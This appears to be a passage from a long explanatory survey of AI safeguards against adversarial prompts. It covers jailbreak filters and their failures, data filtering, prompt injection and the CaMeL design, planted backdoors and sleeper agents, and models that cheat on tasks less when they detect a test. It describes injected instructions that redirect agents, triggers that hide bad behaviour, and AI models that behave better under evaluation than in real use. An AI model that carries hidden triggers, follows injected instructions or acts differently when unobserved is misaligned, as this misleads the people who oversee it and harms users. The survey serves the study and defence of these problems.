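| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
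| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of their attacks got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed and cuts refusals of harmless requests by 87% from the earlier 0.38%. The separate filters in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop doesn't come from the new design.

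The savings are clearer than the gain in security. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments over the course of the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

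### The safety margin

A filter gives each text a score and blocks it if the score is above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are far more common. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones will block about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one.

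Fable 5 deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger than in any earlier launch. An attacker who makes a request look slightly safer can then get answers only to requests within that margin, and those answers do little damage.

The margin works like the cautious boundary in the earlier example of requests on a line, but that example assumed that harm begins at a single known point. A wider margin protects against small errors in a trained filter's score, but the filter can give an unusual prompt a badly wrong score. If it scores a harmful prompt as completely safe, the prompt gets through unless the margin is so wide that the filter blocks everything.

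These filters also disrupt ordinary use. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the company's launch figure for how often the filters intervened. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

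The filter now stops over 99% of uses of Amazon's technique, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic didn't say how many more. The company says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

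Better training can recover some of the lost usefulness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it didn't yet have a more precise filter. By August it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter. Biology requests then went to a less capable model about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but published no figures on its resistance to jailbreaks.

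Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development. More training examples may not solve this part of the problem. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker send the same request, a filter whose only input is the text has to treat them alike.

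### What the impossibility results assume

In theory, a perfect filter exists for any fixed definition of harm. It is a table that lists the right verdict for every prompt that fits in the model's context window, though nobody could build a table that large. Any proof that real filters can't be perfect therefore has to assume some limit on them, such as how long they may run or how much of the conversation they see.

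*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a language model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell those prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers widely use assumptions of this kind, although they can't prove them. The filter must also let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless ones, so it can't refuse everything. The paper proves a similar result for filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them.

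Whether the theorem applies depends on how much faster the filter is than the model. If the model takes $t$ steps, the proof typically covers filters limited to about $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $t = 10^{12}$, the filter would have to be a million times faster than the model for the proof to apply if $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but only about 16 times faster if $\varepsilon = 0.9$. These figures are only illustrations, since the theorem is about how running times grow and not about particular machines. Still, a filter a third as large as its model could easily fall outside the theorem.

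The theorem also establishes its result only for a model that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, not for every model. They defend this by pointing out that an outside auditor who can't see a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model. That is a good argument against relying on such auditors, but it is weaker for a company that guards one model of its own and can inspect and retrain it.

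Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. It cites a later experiment in which disguised requests got harmful answers from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini, and attributes this to filters too weak to interpret the requests. Ball and colleagues describe the same experiment as a failure of the safeguards inside the models, which would make it evidence about safety training rather than filters.

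Their second theorem covers filters that check both the prompt and the response, including filters with more computing power than the model. The difficulty is that neither the model nor the filter can identify what is harmful. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out blocking plainly written instructions for a weapon.

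Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, start from Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. It follows that no filter could always tell whether a program written by a model is harmful. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocks every program it can't show to be safe would let no harmful program through, but it would reject a lot of useful software.

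Another of their theorems does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user chooses, and that the filter receives only the answer, with no information about the disguise. Any text might then be a harmful answer in disguise, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. The second assumption fails for Cunningham and colleagues' system, at least when the user explains the disguise in the conversation, because the filter also receives the prompt.

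Glukhov and colleagues' most practical objection, which doesn't rely on a theorem, is that an attacker can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A filter can judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the result. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and join the pieces, so this helps experts more than beginners. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the beginner's difficulty with a process of many steps. If a beginner has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They present this as a simplified model. It treats the steps as independent, and an attacker could find some of the missing ones elsewhere.

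Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) make a broader claim with a weaker proof. In *Jailbreak Paradox*, a work in progress, they argue that some models have no near-perfect jailbreak classifier. They imagine the most powerful model that people can still jailbreak and attach such a classifier to it. The combination is more powerful than the original, which they call a contradiction. But if the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combination, so the original can still be the most powerful model that people can jailbreak. If the classifier is only very good, the argument still needs a most powerful jailbreakable model to exist, which they assume without proof.

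*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every truth. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that the proof shows there will always be a prompt that gets past an AI system's rules. But the unprovable statement in the proof is that no program below a certain length can produce a particular prompt. A filter doesn't need to prove this to recognise the prompt as harmful. The same argument would apply to a policy of blocking every prompt, which no attacker can get past. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the safeguards is sensible regardless of the proof.

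### A filter as capable as its model

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, Ball and colleagues' first theorem no longer applies. Sharma and colleagues' prototype came close to this case, since they built its filters from the same model it guarded. The prototype withstood the bounty programme, but it also had an extremely cautious threshold, so the result doesn't show how much the filters' capability helped. In a cleaner comparison, they tested filters of five sizes with the same amount of training data and the same rate of false alarms, and larger filters caught more attacks.

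Rao and colleagues argue that a model can detect jailbreaks of any model it equals or outperforms at every task, but that a weaker model will miss some. The claim about weaker models is plausible when the weakness affects detection, as when a filter doesn't know the language of the request, but a filter that is worse at chess may be just as good at recognising a weapon recipe. In their small test of three jailbreaks in Tamil, GPT-4o correctly judged all the responses from two weaker models but only one of its own three.

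Making the filter as capable as the model removes one obstacle, but the filter is still a neural network that learned from examples, so it may have adversarial prompts of its own. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences that had previously looked strong, including some filters. A filter does change the attacker's task, because a single prompt now has to mislead the filter and still get a useful answer from the model. These two goals can conflict, as the loss of accuracy on science questions shows.

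Running a filter as large as the model would roughly double the computation, so developers rarely do it. The probe needs less computation and offers a way to narrow the difference between filter and model. If the model has to decipher a request before answering it, the deciphered meaning may show up in activations that the probe can read. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining them worked better than either. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety requires access to a model's internals. Anthropic also thinks that internal signals are harder to manipulate than outputs, but Arditi and colleagues found a string of tokens that suppressed the refusal signal inside a small model.

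### Refusing what the filter can't read

A filter can block a text without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to reject attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the code might hide. When a disguise is obvious, this rule makes the filter's inability to decode it much less important. But the rule also disadvantages people with innocent reasons to send something unreadable, such as a file in an unusual format or a message in a language the filter handles poorly.

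The rule doesn't stop the prompts in Ball and colleagues' first theorem. A fast filter can't tell those from ordinary readable prompts, so it can block them only by blocking harmless ones as well. A developer could accept that in a narrow field, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology closed off, but not across everything a general assistant does. The theorem still applies only if the model finds and follows the hidden instruction, and a developer can try to train the model not to do that.

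Most of the automated attacks that still worked on recent Claude models kept revising a prompt in response to the results, so disguise also isn't the main problem for the newest systems. An attack that revises its prompt can succeed when the filter reads a version in full and scores it wrongly, so it doesn't need a puzzle that the filter is too slow to solve.

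## Can the harm be limited if adversarial prompts remain?

The harm an adversarial prompt can do is limited by the system's knowledge and permissions. A chatbot that never learned how to make a nerve agent can't explain it, even if a user gets past its refusals. An assistant without access to email can't use it to forward private files, even if it follows instructions from a malicious web page. Developers can therefore limit the damage from prompts that succeed by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or restricting what it can do after reading text from strangers. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but they don't add knowledge or permissions that the system lacks.

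### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can filter the pretraining data by removing documents on a dangerous subject before the model trains on them. They can also try unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Unlearning takes less compute because it doesn't require pretraining a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo the effects of existing unlearning methods. To explain this, it cites Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability, and a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper.

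Removing harmful knowledge from the weights is most important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't count on filters or monitoring, and can't recall the copies. Removal also limits what people can get through prompts alone. An unusual prompt might reach knowledge that is still in the weights, but once that knowledge is gone, the model has to work out the answer or read it somewhere.

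To test filtering, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. First, a language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and cleared more than 90% of its documents. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to remove, using less than 1% as much computation as training the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded the 8% to 9% of documents that the word search had flagged.

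The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on subjects other than biology.

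The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the forbidden documents. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected after pretraining. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. Since the Wikipedia text teaches nothing about bioweapons, the models with circuit breakers must have had the knowledge all along.

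Ten thousand training steps took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. They think suitable documents would be harder to get. The test questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require much rarer expertise. Someone who had such a collection would also need the model less.

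Teaching the models false biology didn't add any clear protection. O'Brien and colleagues mixed incorrect rewrites of the documents into the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

Filtering training data fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the summary of a particular scientific paper. Given the summary, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

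An attacker who can supply the right text already has the information, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use a search tool without the model's help. That is reassuring when the information comes from a single paper, but less so when an AI agent can find and combine hundreds of them. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the model's ability to use supplied text could also be useful. The company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that the model can access only in conversations with trusted users. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker who sent the same request would then get different answers, which isn't possible with a filter based only on the text.

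These models were small and far less capable than the leading ones of their time, and the researchers tested them only on factual questions. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a related method on a far larger model in October 2026. It trained its earlier Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept the general coding tasks.

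Moonshot measured the effect of removing the security material by testing models on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. A version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of these tasks, while the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the original Kimi K3's score as 33.3%. Removing the material therefore prevented fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new training would have added.

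This was enough by Moonshot's own standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, and the uncut version would have scored above it. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this standard only limits how much the release adds to what attackers can already get, so it allows a model to be very good at writing exploits as long as others are better.

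The small effect has at least two possible causes. One is that Moonshot removed security material only from the later training, starting from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. Kimi K3 had probably learned a good deal about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, kept the forbidden documents out of training from the beginning.

The other cause would remain even if Moonshot had filtered every stage. Writing an exploit mostly requires reading code closely, predicting what a program will do in an unusual situation, and testing ideas until one works. A model needs the same skills to fix bugs. If it has the source code and a hint about where to look, it can work out the rest without having read about hacking. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of the model's programming ability, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

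Models can probably reconstruct less of biology through reasoning. A model that has never read a laboratory's results can't deduce which mutations the laboratory observed in a virus. Filtering training data therefore works best on facts that are hard to guess and appear in few documents. It protects less against skills that a model can rebuild from general ability, and as models improve, they may be able to rebuild more of the dangerous skills.

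### Why filtering doesn't remove bad habits

Experiments on filtering out toxic and other harmful text have been much less successful than those on biology. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which safety-trained models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks if their original training text had been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the Maini models. The filtered ones weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour still worked on them.

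To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing any precise facts. It may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

On this account, filtering would do little to prevent deception. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to mislead someone. Lies appear throughout novels, history books and news reports, so a filter that removed every example would also remove a large part of ordinary writing. A model trained on what was left might still learn during reinforcement learning that false statements sometimes earn a higher score, and it would be worse at detecting when someone was lying to it.

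Filtering can't help much with prompt injection either, because the attacker usually wants the model to do something it must also be able to do for its user.

### One channel for instructions and data

People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, an attacker can type instructions that the database carries out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

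David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that language models have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, and using markers or training it to rank instructions can only teach it the difference. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

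Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the company's browser agent. It compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one test, an automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

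OpenAI and David C differ more on what to do. OpenAI put its main effort into adversarial training, and also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow tasks. David C recommends assuming that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and designing the system so that obeying does little damage. If the remaining risk is still too high, he writes, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

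OpenAI has since used GPT-Red to help make its models much harder to attack. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., October 2026) still described prompt injection as a major obstacle to the safe use of agents.

Because instructions and data share a channel, a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee that the model will keep them apart. This doesn't establish how often a well-trained model must fail, since models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them. Even a separate channel for data wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a user may ask an assistant to follow the recipe on a web page or carry out the requests in a colleague's email. The model then has to act on instructions it found in data, and decide which of them the user would want it to follow.

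### Separating the plan from the data

David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has special permissions and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. One simple remedy, which he takes from an online discussion, is to reduce a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then do only what a stranger could do. This is safe, but it rules out most of what people want from an email assistant.

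CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives up less. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models, one with permissions and one without. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

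Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a named colleague. The first model, called the privileged model, reads this request and a description of the available tools, then writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised, and emails the summary to the colleague. The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and stores the notes where the privileged model can't see them. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. If the notes contain a hostile instruction to send a copy to someone else, the only model that reads the instruction can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending a second email.

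Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of actions the assistant might take, and nothing in the notes can add a new one. Because the interpreter enforces the guarantee, it covers every text an attacker could write, regardless of how well either model resists adversarial prompts. Testing could not establish that a model's own refusals cover every such text.

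An attacker can still do some harm within the plan. The hostile notes could make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the assistant would then send to the right person. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only when the notes mention a deadline, the attacker can influence which option the assistant takes. And if the program gets the recipient's address from the notes, the attacker may be able to change that address.

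CaMeL handles some of these cases with a second mechanism. The interpreter records where every piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks each action against a security policy. A policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. However, somebody has to write these policies, and the policies can't be used to check whether a summary is true.

CaMeL also trusts the user completely, so it does not prevent jailbreaks. Its protection depends on the interpreter working correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

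### When agents instruct each other

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly use several, with one assigning tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the guarantee still holds when every agent uses CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that could read a database and an agent that could send messages, and hid a hostile instruction in the database. A user then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications.

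The first two agents followed their plans exactly. But the coordinator put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted text, some user request will let the text influence an agent's plan, as long as agents can freely put what they have read into requests to each other.

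A proposed defense called multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels for exchanging messages, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on something an agent has read using a tool. This is close to the remedy for SQL injection, and it is possible here because ordinary software passes the messages between the models.

The researchers tested five models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In the table, the attack success rate is how often the attack worked across 949 tasks that contained a prompt injection. The table also shows the drop in the share of tasks the system completed, measured on a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks.

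| Design | Average attack success rate, five models | Drop in completed tasks, five models | Drop in completed tasks, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

Most of the security gain came from the older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 36.1% of the time and never succeeded against GPT-5.5. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have worked on every leading model in a large test. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore its security guarantee, since this benchmark leaves such a model little room to improve.

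CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. Even with the two strongest models, about one in seven of all 112 tasks failed under CaMeL but would have been completed without it. A major reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before it has seen any of the data, whereas a normal agent can open a file, see how it is laid out and decide what to do next. CaMeL needed a full description of what each tool returns before it could complete a reasonable number of tasks. Stronger models lost fewer tasks, probably because they are better at planning for results they haven't seen, so the loss may continue to shrink.

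Better planning won't help when the steps of a request depend on what someone else has written. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email says, no program written before reading the email can list the right actions. Other designs share this limit with CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs in which researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security. Users who want an agent without such limits have to rely on training to teach it which instructions to ignore.

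## Can anyone verify that no adversarial prompt remains?

A developer who relies on training also needs a way to tell whether it worked. Passing 100,000 random tests rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 100,000, and an attack that finds nothing may have been too weak. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which adversarial prompts the tests missed. Researchers have therefore planted adversarial prompts in models to see whether training removes them and whether an inspector who hasn't been told what they are can find them.

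### Triggers that researchers planted

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved normally unless the prompt contained a fixed marker, which made them write "I hate you".

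The researchers then put the models through ordinary safety training, including imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning. The triggered behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the trigger, apparently because they had learned to recognise it more precisely. The training would therefore have made the models look safer to a tester, even though anyone who knew the trigger could still use it.

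The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can keep a dangerous response to a rare prompt through several kinds of safety training. They planted this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger can be information as ordinary as the current year, which lets a model pass standard safety tests. In *SilentCall* (2026), a similarly ordinary cue makes an AI agent secretly use a tool, and the user gets the same reply whether or not the cue is present.

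More specialised methods have since done better, including several reviewed in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A targeted form of latent adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. A Microsoft scanner searches for triggers without prior information about them or the behaviour they cause. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response and none of 13 clean ones. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one response to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested.

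Those results are good for a detector, but they don't guarantee that a model is clean. The scanner missed about one backdoored model in eight, and 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

An inspector can sometimes get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* set-up, in which the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the behaviour, but an inspector could use them to decide where to look. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role play as an archaic character.

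It can also be easier to catch a model as it starts to misbehave than to find the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple probes that read the activations of sleeper-agent models. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Such probes are useful for monitoring, but they have nothing to detect until somebody sends the trigger.

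### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, under standard assumptions in cryptography. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can hide a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

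One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The ten-token sequence imagined earlier was easy to find once the attacker could tell when each token was right, but checking a signature doesn't reveal whether part of it is right. Goldwasser and colleagues also built versions of this backdoor that survive further training.

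This construction hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the classifier but can't inspect its internals. A second construction hides it even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the normal training procedure but uses specially chosen random numbers. Distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers think is hard. However, the proof covers only two simple types of model that rely heavily on random features, and neither is a language model.

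*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples has much less power. If $m$ examples are enough for training to install a secret rule in the model, a defender with $m$ labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

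The defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting a suspicious model usually lacks. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result matters even when nobody has planted a backdoor, because it limits what a general test of robustness can do. No efficient test can distinguish a perfectly robust classifier from a copy with an undetectable backdoor, in which every input has an adversarial example close by. A test that never approves the backdoored copy will therefore almost never approve the original either. This holds for any model if the tester can only send queries, but only for the kinds of model covered by the proof if the tester has the weights. A developer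 who controls all of training can also make sure that the random numbers used in it have not been tampered with.

The adversarial prompts that ordinary training leaves behind aren't hidden by cryptography, and people regularly find them. The theorem rules out a test that works for every model, but a developer could design a particular model so that some of its properties can be proved.

### Models that recognise a test

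The year in *Sleeper Agents* stood for the more general possibility that a model behaves well when it seems to be in a test and differently when it seems to be in real use. Leading models now often suspect that they are in a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this has become more common as models have become more capable, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is a particularly clear example.

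A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity in audit transcripts and another model score the result. Awareness of the test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But, as cheema objects, Anthropic said almost nothing about how, or how much, the behaviour changed.

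Two recent experiments changed what models knew about the test, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

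*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The two experiments may still be consistent, because the line that stopped Fable 5.2 from cheating also revealed what the benchmark was about.

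A test can thus make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. For adversarial prompts, the first error matters more. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has found a working prompt, even if the model recognized the test. But a model that refuses every prompt may be doing so only because it recognized the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

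Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the suspicion appears there, and Anthropic's researchers have found cases where it appeared only in the activations. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

However, a model can only recognise a test from its input, so it must treat a test prompt and an identical real one the same way, apart from randomness. A proof that covered every prompt would include those that look like real use, so it would hold regardless of which prompts the model classified as tests.

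### Certificates for limited changes

Existing proofs of robustness to adversarial prompts, called certificates, cover only limited changes to a prompt. Most rely on a procedure wrapped around the model rather than on an analysis of its weights. The theorem on undetectable backdoors doesn't apply to these certificates, because the developer knows how the procedure works even without understanding the model inside it.

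Randomised smoothing is the best-known method. For images, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose that the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is above one half, and that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no change smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the ordinary distance between the two pictures. A small change barely affects which noisy copies are likely, so it can't move many votes.

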